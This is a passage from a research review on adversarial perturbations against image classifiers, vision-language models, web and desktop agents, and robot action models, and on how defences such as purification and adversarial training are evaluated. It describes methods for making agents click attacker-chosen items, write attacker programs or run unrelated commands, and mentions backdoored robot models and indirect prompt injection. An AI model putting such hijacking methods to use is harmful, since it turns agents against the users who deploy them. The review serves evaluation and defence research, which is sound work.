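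Adapting an attack takes skill, which is one reason so many weak evaluations get published. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can do this. In the paper's final version, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real defences, compared with 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Published attacks had already broken some of the real defences, so an agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence works.

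An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, isn't always stronger than a non-adaptive one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns text attacks, compares the two in 24 cases. The non-adaptive attack did better in 8 of them, sometimes because the search for an effective attack had gone more smoothly on the undefended model. An evaluator should therefore run both.

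Reports of successful attacks can also be wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an attack that seemed to reduce one defence to near-zero accuracy had changed image values by about 83/255, when the intended limit was 8/255.

### Compression, resizing and purification

A purifier cleans an image before the model receives it, sometimes just by JPEG compression, blurring or resizing. DiffPure, the best-known of the more elaborate purifiers, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Similar cleaning removed artists' protective perturbations, but the artists had to choose their perturbations before anyone chose a cleaning method, whereas an attacker can wait until the defence is known.

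JPEG compression weakened Attention Hijacking, but the search for those perturbations had not accounted for compression. Athalye and colleagues did account for it in 2018 and got the chosen label every time on ImageNet photographs. Their attacks also worked despite cropping and rescaling. Ordinary handling of image files therefore protects mainly against attackers who haven't planned for it.

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test because they are random and run a large network many times. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a fairly weak purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack processed 16 images per day on each A100 GPU, and the purifier's estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. *FlowPure* (2025) notes that researchers have often overestimated how robust such purifiers are. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attackers have since broken DiffPure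 by computing gradients through all the denoising steps.

In a large re-test from July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a method that takes less compute. They put eight purifiers in front of the same ImageNet classifier and first used ordinary PGD, without accounting for the purifier. Then they computed perturbations through a light diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, averaging over its randomness, and tried them on all eight. This took 2.3 minutes per image and required no access to the purifiers under test. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier misclassified.

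| Purifier | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Noise and blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

ContrastDiff looks almost perfect against ordinary PGD, which adds only 0.4 percentage points to the errors that occur anyway, but the adaptive attack fools the classifier behind it more than half the time. Across the eight purifiers, ordinary PGD succeeds about 16% of the time on average and the adaptive attack about 79%. Wang and colleagues report higher averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, because they include the classifier with no purifier.

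*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents DCDefense and reports that it outperforms most adversarial training and purification methods by a substantial margin. The two evaluations used different attacks and settings, so the new result doesn't refute that ranking, but it does show that a good ranking may be weak evidence of robustness to the next attack.

The re-test used a classifier, and purifiers for generative models have had less scrutiny. As of June 2026, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reported no known published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend, a diffusion-based defence for models that combine images and text, or the two main diffusion purifiers for text. Given the results in the table, this reflects a gap in testing and is little evidence that these defences are robust.

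### Training on the attack

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of two of their nine defences, and both used adversarial training. In the version that Mądry and colleagues developed, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (X, y) of [ max over δ of L(F_θ(X + δ), y) ]

F_θ is the classifier with weights θ, and the average is over the training photographs X and their correct labels y. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The developer perturbs a batch of photographs to make the current classifier mislabel them, adjusts the weights so that it labels the perturbed copies correctly, and then computes new perturbations against the new weights. If each attack takes ten PGD steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

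PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the classifier learns to resist the perturbations that the search finds, so a weak search gives weak protection. The thermometer encoding defence included adversarial training, but the encoding hampered the attack used in that training. Its reported accuracy was 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%.

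The public ranking RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the highest RobustBench scores as 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The ranking's newest entry dates from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere.

Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a step to classifiers that have already gone through adversarial training. Whenever a number inside the network is close to its usual average, the step replaces it with that average. This is another form of rounding, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks the gradient. In their tests, the step still helped against black-box attacks, and an adaptive attack lowered accuracy only slightly. Without the step, the same classifiers scored 73.71% and 59.56%, which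 are the safer figures to rely on. These are still upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them.

Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The most robust classifiers on record correctly classify 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 78.8% of unaltered ImageNet images, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% and 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models with the same architecture and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The protection is also narrow, since a classifier trained to resist faint changes across the whole image may still be fooled by an adversarial patch.

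### A guarantee with a small radius

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. The defender adds random noise to every value in the photograph, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this thousands of times. The final answer is the label that comes up most often. No perturbation shorter than R can change that answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The symbols mean the following:

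- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with image values on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve).
- p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, say "banana".
- p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up, say "toaster".
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of such numbers are below 1.28.
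- R is the certified radius. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

The proof works because a perturbation only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and two such distributions with nearby centres largely overlap. At worst, a shift of length r lowers the probability of "banana" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises that of "toaster" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two values are equal when r = R.

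With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 × 224 image by the full 8/255 has length √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2, which is 38 times R. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.32 evenly over the image, each value changes by about a fifth of a brightness step.

More certainty about the label helps only a little. If 100,000 noisy copies were all classified as "banana", the defender could be 99.9% confident that p_A exceeds 0.99993, which would give a radius of about 0.95. Stronger noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but certifying a radius of 12.2 with p_A = 0.9 would require a σ of about 9.5, more than nine times the whole range from black to white. Noise that strong would completely hide the photograph. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also notes that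 certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot notice, and that the method takes a lot of computation.

A perturbation beyond the certified radius may still fail, so the certificate gives a lower limit on robustness. The best known attack gives an upper limit, and the gap between the two is wide for budgets such as 8/255. The certificate also depends on a vote over labels, which is hard to apply to a model that writes free text because its answers to noisy copies of the input will seldom match word for word.

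### Vision encoders that resist perturbation

Since LLaVA uses a public vision encoder, a developer can protect it by replacing that encoder with a sturdier one. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, propose a form of adversarial training for this, called FARE. With E for the original encoder and E_θ for the copy in training, it solves

min over θ of the average over X of [ max over δ of ‖E_θ(X + δ) − E(X)‖² ]

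FARE trains the new encoder to give a perturbed photograph the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one. This needs no labels, and because the embeddings stay close to the originals, the rest of LLaVA doesn't need to change. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify labelled ImageNet pictures. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that FARE is meant to avoid the overfitting this causes, and proposes a successor that uses better text to guide the training.

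Schlarmann and colleagues report that LLaVA with an encoder trained at 4/255 resists attack and still writes high-quality answers. Such encoders contain no rounding or random steps, so PGD with full access to them needs little adaptation. Wang and colleagues ran such an attack, also at 4/255, on questions about photographs that LLaVA had answered correctly, and counted any wrong answer as a success. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time with the original encoder, compared with 13.8% for the robust encoders FARE and TeCoA and 12.8% for SimCLIP, another robust encoder.

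The 35.0% success rate on the unprotected model should raise doubts about the other three figures. At the same budget, VMA almost always made LLaVA deny that an object was in the picture. The tasks differ, but when an attack usually fails on an unprotected model, its failure on a protected one is weak evidence of robustness. The robust encoders also share weaknesses. Images computed with FARE fooled the version with SimCLIP 11.6% of the time, almost as often as images computed with SimCLIP itself, so an attacker could use a public robust encoder as the surrogate for a private one.

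*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that its method, R-Adapt, beats FARE by 6.8 percentage points under PGD and 8.5 under a stronger variant. The tests also include the other parts of AutoAttack, one of which uses no gradients and so helps check for gradient masking. However, these gains are for a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

*PDA* (2026) combines a VLM's answers to several differently worded inputs and leaves the encoder unchanged. The paper tests this method with adaptive attacks that average over the wordings, apparently at a budget of 2/255. On one set of questions about images, the defended model's accuracy was 75% under PGD and between 70% and 74% under the adaptive attacks, compared with 45% for the undefended model under PGD. This is better practice than most, but two results suggest that the search for perturbations was weak. Raising the PGD budget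 from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the defended accuracy only from 75% to 72%, and the undefended model still got 39% right at 8/255.

### Checking a reported failure

The following questions apply to any report that an attack failed, including the later claims that flow-matching robot models are robust. The second and third draw on signs of gradient masking listed by Athalye and colleagues.

1. Does the same attack, at the same budget, succeed on an undefended model? If not, the attack is too weak to test the defence.
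2. Does it succeed more often as the budget grows, and every time when there is no limit?
3. Does the main attack do better than a single gradient step, random guessing and images transferred from another model? Thermometer encoding failed here: its designers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while transferred images left only 67%.
4. Did someone adapt the attack to this model, with replacements for steps that have no slope, averages over any randomness, and enough steps that more would make no difference?
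5. Did an untargeted attack fail as well? A model that never writes the chosen sentence may still describe the photograph wrongly.

If the answer to any of these questions is no, or the report doesn't give it, the attack may have failed because it was too weak. Five yes answers are good evidence that the model is robust, but only to the budget and type of perturbation tested. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can seem robust because of masked gradients even when it shows none of the usual signs of them.

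## Can a perturbed image choose the actions of a game player or software agent?

Suppose a user asks a web agent, a program that operates a browser, to buy bananas, and an attacker can perturb a picture on the page. The attacker may have one of three goals:

- Failure: the agent does not buy bananas.
- A chosen action: the agent clicks on a toaster.
- A chosen task: the agent orders the toaster, from selecting it to paying.

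As with classifiers, making an agent fail is usually easier than making it take a chosen action. A chosen task usually takes several actions, and each one changes what the agent sees next. If an attacker had to force ten actions separately, with a 90% chance of success each time, the whole task would succeed only about 35% of the time. The attacker may not need to force every action, though. An agent made to select a toaster may go on to pay for it without further interference, and a single command can sometimes complete the whole task.

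### Game players

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested networks that had learned by trial and error to play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chose the next move. They altered every frame with the fast gradient sign method to make the network's preferred move less likely.

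In many cases, a budget of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the frame as an ordinary image would erase the perturbation, and the attacker had to change the numbers just before they entered the network. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an independent study of a Pong player, also found that very small perturbations were enough.

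Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change instead of the change to each pixel. The attack then altered a few pixels a lot, and in one Pong example it drew a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on a separately trained network lowered scores less, especially if that network had learned with a different algorithm, but the drop was still significant in most games.

A lower score shows only that the player failed. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to steer players to a chosen point in the game, using a second network that predicts how the screen will look after a series of moves. Their attack repeats four steps:

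1. Sample 2,000 series of moves and keep the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target screen.
2. Sample new series that resemble those 400, and repeat the selection until one series remains as the plan.
3. Perturb the current frame with Carlini and Wagner's attack so that the player makes the first planned move.
4. Let the game advance, then make a new plan from the new screen.

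Replanning lets the attack recover when the player doesn't make the intended move. With changes of less than two brightness steps, players reached targets up to about 40 moves away more than 70% of the time in three of five games. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and predicting the screen was a bigger obstacle than controlling the player's next move.

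A trial counted as a success if the final screen was close enough to the target screen. After only a few moves, the two screens might look similar even without an attack, so the short-range results need a comparison with an unattacked player.

Lin and colleagues also made players fail by perturbing a frame only when the player strongly preferred one move to another, such as when the Pong ball was close to the paddle. Perturbing 25% of the frames this way lowered scores as much as perturbing all of them.

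In both studies, the attacker could compute a new perturbation for every frame, but someone who uploads a picture to a website has to finish the perturbation before any agent sees the picture.

### When the action is text

Many software agents are VLMs with software around them. The software takes a screenshot, the VLM writes a reply containing a command such as "click [21]", and the software extracts and executes the command. An attacker with the model's weights can choose a command as the target text and optimize the perturbation with the same token-by-token loss used for "This is a toaster."

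In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) perturbed whole screenshots, with full access to two open models, to make the models either miss the correct element or click one the attacker chose. Both models write the position of a click as digits on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The click missed the correct element 75% of the time on OS-Atlas and 73% on UGround, but landed on the attacker's chosen element only 45% and 63% of the time. Part of the gap arises because an answer without valid coordinates counted as a miss but could not count as a chosen click. The targeted test also used only the 896 of 1,272 tasks that had a suitable second element.

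The two goals needed different losses. To cause a miss, Ran and Zhao computed the average value of each digit, weighted by the model's probabilities, and pushed the resulting position away from the correct one. An average is a poor guide to a chosen position. If the model gives the digits 1, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36, the average is 5, but the model writes 1. For a chosen click, they therefore raised the probability of each target digit directly. For one three-digit coordinate, the loss is

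L = −(100 log p₁ + 10 log p₂ + log p₃) / 111

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the correct hundreds, tens and ones digits. An error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click 100 times as far as the same error in the ones digit, so it gets 100 times the weight. This loss raised targeted success by 32 and 47 percentage points over the best earlier method they tested.

An attacker outside the laboratory usually controls only one picture on the screen. The agent's software may shrink the screenshot and draw numbered boxes on it before the VLM receives it. The picture may appear in a different place each time, next to different items and with a different box number. The attacker doesn't know what the user has asked for or what the agent has already done. Studies of this situation sometimes call the altered picture a "patch", but they limit how much each pixel value can change, so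 it is a perturbation confined to one region.

### One picture on a web page

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) created 200 attack tasks in a test environment with a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. The attacker was an ordinary user who could change one of their own pictures by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. The picture took up less than 5% of the page. The goals included getting the agent to add the attacker's product to the basket or report a wrong colour or price.

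The researchers chose tasks that an agent had completed without an attack, and started each run on the page with the perturbed image. The success rates therefore don't account for the chance that an agent never sees the image. The table shows the results for agents based on GPT-4o.

| Attack | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| On a separate model that describes pictures for GPT-4o | White-box access to that model | 31% |
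| Computed on CLIP; GPT-4o describes the pictures first | Black-box | 19% |
| Computed on CLIP; GPT-4o uses the screenshot directly | Black-box | 10% |

In the first row, 92% of the descriptions contained the attacker's text, and GPT-4o acted on about a third of them. The same attack succeeded 67% of the time with the older GPT-4V. This is the highest success rate the paper's abstract reports against agents built on closed models, but the perturbation worked only on the open captioning model, which then passed the attacker's words to GPT-4V as text. The 10% is a better measure of what a perturbation did when a closed model processed the image itself.

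In a simulated test, the CLIP attack also succeeded more often when the picture took up a larger share of the screenshot, with the success rate rising from 29% to 55%. When the page also had text that correctly described the original picture, the rates fell to 13% for the smaller picture and 38% for the larger one.

Having an agent check its own work can make an attack either less or more likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues added a component that reviews the agent's first attempt and can trigger a second. This lowered the success rate of the first attack in the table from 31% to 25% when the reviewer received correct descriptions, but raised it to 36% when the perturbed image also misled the reviewer.

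### A whole program in one reply

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent that uses the open model Llama 3.2 Vision to control a Windows computer. The agent writes Python code, so an attacker can force a whole program in one reply instead of a series of separate actions. They perturbed about a seventh of the screenshot, within either the desktop background or a picture in a social media post. The targets were two programs, 33 and 52 tokens long. One overloaded the computer's memory and the other opened a chosen website.

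A reply counted as a success only if it matched the target exactly. The table gives success rates in per cent, with ranges that cover both programs and both locations.

| Optimised on | Tested on | Greedy decoding | Random choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one screen | The same request and screen | 100 | 100 |
| One request and one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100 | 31–66 |
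| One request and one screen | Same request, new screens | 0 | 0 |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100 | 75–90 |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | The same, with other software numbering the items on screen | 40–98 | 24–71 |

The attacker has to plan for variety from the start, as with attacks that make a VLM write a fixed sentence. But the new screens were only moderately different, because the icons or the other posts changed while the perturbed picture stayed in the middle of the desktop or came first in the feed.

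In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to find the social media site itself, which took one to ten steps. With greedy decoding, the agent produced the two programs 67% and 42% of the time on new screens. By then the input also included the agent's record of its earlier actions, which may explain some of the drop.

### Pages that change

In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that real pages vary much more than this. Two searches for the same product can put a picture in different places, beside different content. When they simulated such changes, earlier attacks, including Aichberger and colleagues', had success rates close to zero. Their method, Chameleon, uses a language model to generate many versions of a page and adds a loss term that draws the agent's attention to the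 picture. They report that, on four open models and six simulated websites, it did much better than earlier attacks.

Han, Li and colleagues reported much higher rates with a method called WebMirage in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (October 2026). They used six open VLMs and 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, and perturbed a single picture within a budget of 16/255. An attempt counted as a success only if the browser actually clicked the attacker's item. They kept only tasks in which the unattacked agent had chosen something else, so the rates exclude choices the agent would have made anyway.

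WebMirage's average success rate was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Chameleon, which was designed to make agents open a fixed web address. Han and colleagues gave it a fixed item number as its target, but the correct number changes with the layout. WebMirage works out the correct number for each simulated page. It also applies the loss only to the tokens that determine the command, about 10 on average instead of the 88 in a full reply. When the full reply was the target, WebMirage's success rate was 70.4%.

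The attack still worked most of the time when conditions changed. New layouts lowered the success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, and rewording the request lowered it from 94% to 90%. In a harder test on shopping pages, which changed the items around the image and moved it by three positions, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. JPEG compression reduced the overall rate from 91.9% to 75.2%, and halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 reduced the rate on shopping pages from 94% to 73%.

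WebMirage also achieved a chosen task, in a limited sense. With one type of agent, 90.0% of attempts produced the chosen click, and 86.9% went on to the final purchase, booking or choice of provider. The attacker forced one choice, and the agent completed the rest because the user had asked it to buy or book something. Agents chose the attacker's item only about 2% to 3% of the time when it had nothing to do with the request, so the attack mainly replaces one suitable item with another.

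### From the command to its effect

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, aimed at commands that had nothing to do with the user's request, such as copying a file or stopping a service. They perturbed a picture of 700 by 500 pixels on a web page by up to about 32 brightness steps. They computed a separate perturbation for each of five open models, with full access, and measured success at three points in 600 cases:

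- The model wrote the target text in 84.5% of cases.
- The agent's software recognised the target action in 47.0%.
- The computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%.

Results varied widely between the five models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the target text every time, so it would rank as the most vulnerable if only the text were checked, but the attack never achieved the attacker's goal on that model. On the small version of Qwen3.5, it achieved the goal in 56% of cases. Attacks failed when agents wrote commands in the wrong format, clicked in the wrong place or went back to the user's task.

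The user's tasks in this study already required the agent to open a terminal (a window for typed commands), which probably made the attacker's goal easier to reach. In some successful runs, the agent executed the attacker's command and then finished the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not have noticed the attack. The perturbation produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials in its original position on the page, but in none of 96 trials across eight other positions.

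### Readable instructions and visible objects

An attacker can also write an instruction on the page for the agent to read. Wu and colleagues found that this worked on GPT-4o 40% of the time, more often than any of their perturbations. When Han and colleagues added an instruction to the item's text, it worked less than 10% of the time on open models. The two studies used different wording and models, so these rates don't show that one kind of attack is stronger in general.

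*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds visible buttons and other interface elements to screenshots, and counts any click outside the correct element as a successful attack. It therefore measures distraction, not whether a perturbation can make an agent take a chosen action.

How much of the page the attacker controls also matters. *SnapGuard* (2026) distinguishes someone who supplies a picture from someone who owns the website. *WebInject* (2025) applies a perturbation to the rendered page, but does so through code that an ordinary seller could not add to the site.

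### Other models

These attacks transfer poorly between unrelated models. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one picture on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it failed on a fourth. Han and colleagues got better results between closely related models, with success rates of 81% to 94%, perhaps because it is easier to make an agent click one of a few suitable items than to make it output an exact program. Between different model families, the rate fell to between 4.5% and 24%. Some of those successes could be luck, since an agent disrupted by the perturbation will sometimes pick the attacker's item by chance, but the perturbation made the target command more likely on every model they tested.

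Both 2026 studies that measured executed actions attacked open models, and Han and colleagues used mostly older ones. The black-box results on GPT-4o, which is now old too, are the closest evidence on closed agents. Newer closed models still misdescribe some perturbed photographs, which could affect what a shopping agent buys. However, the studies of those models measured descriptions rather than actions, and an agent can also read the page's text.

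## Why do attacks that stop one robot model fail on the next?

A web agent's commands are text, so an attacker can use much the same loss on any VLM whose weights are open. Robot models output movements, which they represent in different ways. An attack that stops one robot can therefore fail on the next because its loss doesn't suit the way the next model produces actions, even if the attacker has that model's weights. It can also fail because the attacker has only a finished patch, computed on the first model, that doesn't transfer.

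### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) processes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", much as a VLM does, but its last part produces an action instead of text. For a typical robot arm, an action is seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it.

The robot carries out the action, the cameras record the new scene, and the model runs again. This closed loop can repeat hundreds of times in one task.

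OpenVLA, an open model that many of these studies attack, divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and has a token for each bin. If the range runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide. With these bins, choosing a movement is classification with 256 labels, so an attacker can use the same losses as against a classifier.

π0-FAST also writes tokens, but its action tokeniser, FAST, compresses a whole series of actions into fewer tokens, somewhat as JPEG compresses a block of pixels. One token can affect several actions, and neighbouring token numbers don't stand for neighbouring movements.

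The related model π0 writes no action tokens. It uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers in place of the next few actions and turns them into usable ones in K steps, usually ten:

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + (1/K) · v(Aₖ, o)

Here Aₖ is the unfinished series of actions after k steps, and o contains the images, the instruction and the arm's current position, which the model receives as input. The network computes the velocity v, and each step adds the step size times v to Aₖ. If one value starts at −0.4 and its velocity stays at 1.0, ten steps of size 0.1 bring it to 0.6.

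Developers train the network to predict A − ε from the mixture τA + (1 − τ)ε, where A is a real action and ε is noise. The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the real action at τ = 1.

### Three patches, a text attack and a frozen arm

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed adversarial patches for OpenVLA. Each covered about 5% of the camera image, or roughly 50 by 50 pixels, and the search rotated and skewed it at random so that it would not depend on one viewing angle. They saw a problem with the ordinary untargeted loss, which only has to push the model out of the correct bin. The next bin along is wrong too, but it hardly changes the movement. They therefore designed three other losses:

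- The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pulls each chosen value towards whichever end of its range is further from the correct value.
- The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) turns the gripper's movement away from the correct direction.
- The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) makes the model write one chosen value, usually zero, at every step.

For UADA, let p_b be the probability of bin b and y_b its position in the range. The attacker minimises

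(Σ_b p_b · y_b − y_far)²

where y_far is the far end. The sum is the average movement the model has in mind, the same device that Ran and Zhao used to make software agents miss a button. UPA minimises

α · cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖

where a is the correct movement and a′ the one the model makes with the patch in view. The first term is lowest when the two point in opposite directions, and the second shrinks as they move apart. TMA uses the usual cross-entropy loss for a chosen label.

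On LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tasks in four sets of ten, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. When the attacks targeted the three position values, UADA and TMA raised the failure rate to 100% and UPA raised it to 89.7%. But an attack using the ordinary untargeted loss also reached 99.5%, so UADA could hardly raise the failure rate further. UADA produced larger errors in the movements, which may matter for safety.

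A robot task is easy to spoil because small errors add up in a closed loop. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a constant 0.03 to every value in π0's actions, which is 1.5% of the range, or about four of OpenVLA's bins. The success rate fell from 96% to 23%. A patch that stays in view can push the arm the same way at every step, so it doesn't need to cause a large error at any single step.

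TMA is targeted only in a narrow sense. The attacker chooses a number for part of the arm's movement, but Wang and colleagues counted failed tasks. An arm that can't move sideways will fail most of them. When TMA held just the rotation around one axis at zero, the failure rate was only 67.6%, because many of the tasks don't need that rotation. The next section covers attacks that aim at a whole chosen task, such as TRAP and TRACO.

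A real robot arm failed in 43% of trials with a UADA patch. Wang and colleagues used only tasks that the robot had completed without the patch, which excluded tasks it clearly couldn't do. But a robot that completes a task once may fail the next time, and they don't report how often it failed when it repeated these tasks without a patch.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) studied how far VLAs inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. Their attack adds calculated tokens to the user's instruction to produce a specific wrong action. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an adaptation of GCG, the token search that Zou and colleagues used on chatbots.

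*FreezeVLA* (2025) alters the image so that the robot ignores its instructions and stays still. It uses min–max optimisation, which combines two searches, one for the conditions hardest for the attack and one for an image that still freezes the robot under them.

### The same attacks on three models

Most of these attacks had been tested only on OpenVLA in simulation. Li and colleagues re-ran them on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST, using all four LIBERO sets. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

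| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA patch | Task failure | 100 | 39.5 | – |
| UPA patch | Task failure | 94.2 | 43.6 | – |
| TMA patch | Task failure | 100 | 54.7 | 24.8 |
| PGD | Motionless arm | 17.0 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| Text attack | Motionless arm | 79.1 | 6.9 | 0 |
| FreezeVLA | Motionless arm | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |

Comparing the rows is unsafe because they use two definitions of a successful attack. Any failed task counts as a success for the patches, while the other three attacks succeed only if the arm stays still for the whole trial. An arm that swings about and drops the banana would therefore count as a failure for those three. The text attack was meant to cause particular wrong movements, so this measure misses its successes unless the chosen action was to stay still.

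The patch rates also include tasks that the models would have failed anyway. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such failures make this measure hard to interpret, but they didn't subtract them. Another part of their study gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. They trained versions of each model with a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, and recorded how often those versions failed when the trigger was absent:

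- OpenVLA: 8% to 12%
- SpatialVLA: 39% to 43%
- π0-FAST: 22% to 25%

If the attacked models failed without a patch about as often as the backdoored ones did, then TMA had almost no effect on π0-FAST, where the failure rate was 24.8%, and UADA and UPA had almost none on SpatialVLA. TMA would have caused perhaps 12 to 16 percentage points of extra failures on SpatialVLA. This comparison is only a guide because the backdoored models were trained differently, but it suggests that the patches transferred even less well than the table implies.

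The same doubt applies to a test on a real robot arm. Li and colleagues placed a printed TMA patch in front of a robot running π0-FAST, and the robot failed 42.5% of the time. They give no failure rate for that robot without the patch, but their backdoored robot failed 40% of its ordinary trials.

Background failures matter much less when the measured outcome is a motionless arm, because a working robot seldom stands still for a whole trial. On three of the four LIBERO sets, π0-FAST stayed still in less than 1% of trials under PGD. The 59.8% rate under FreezeVLA must therefore be mostly due to the attack, so an altered image can control π0-FAST to some extent.

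PGD's low scores are weaker evidence about the models. PGD froze OpenVLA only 17% of the time, although other attacks stopped that model almost every time, so it was too weak to test the other two models.

### Is it the way the model produces actions?

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between models to the action tokeniser, and argue that models that sort actions into simple bins are easier to attack. The tokeniser clearly matters for two of the patches, UADA and UPA. Both treat the output as a position in an ordered range, which doesn't work with FAST's tokens, so Li and colleagues could not run them on π0-FAST. A differently designed loss might avoid this mismatch between the attack and the model.

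The tokeniser is a less convincing explanation of robustness. Like OpenVLA, SpatialVLA divides movements into bins, though it adapts them to the data, yet the UADA attack did far worse on it than on OpenVLA. SpatialVLA also receives information about the three-dimensional position of what is in the image, and the three models differ in their training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

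Guo and colleagues instead credit π0's robustness to the way it generates actions from noise. In their tests under 17 disturbances, π0's success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher than π0-FAST's and 27.9 points higher than OpenVLA's. The comparison with π0-FAST is more informative because the two models share the same underlying VLM. The gap with OpenVLA includes a difference that exists even without disturbances, since π0 completed 96% of its tasks when undisturbed, whereas OpenVLA completed 76.5% in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

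But none of the 17 disturbances is an image perturbation calculated from gradients. Five alter the robot's actions after the model has produced them. Six degrade the camera image with noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation or shifts. Three change the surroundings, for example by adding objects or pushing the arm, and three reword the instruction. One of the rewordings is called "adversarial prompts", but it consists of typing errors and distracting remarks. Guo and colleagues used PGD only in training, to make a model more robust.

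The image noise was very strong, with a standard deviation of 70 brightness steps, yet π0 still completed 51.4% of its tasks. OpenVLA completed 0.8%. These results are useful for judging how a robot would perform with a bad camera, but they are weak evidence about adversarial perturbations, which do far more damage than random noise of the same size.

The two explanations concern different kinds of robustness. In *AttackVLA*, π0-FAST resisted best even though it writes its actions token by token, like OpenVLA. Li and colleagues didn't test π0, however. Guo and colleagues compared π0 with π0-FAST, but not under calculated attacks on the image. A fair test would design the strongest available attack for each of these two related models.

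### Attacking the first denoising step

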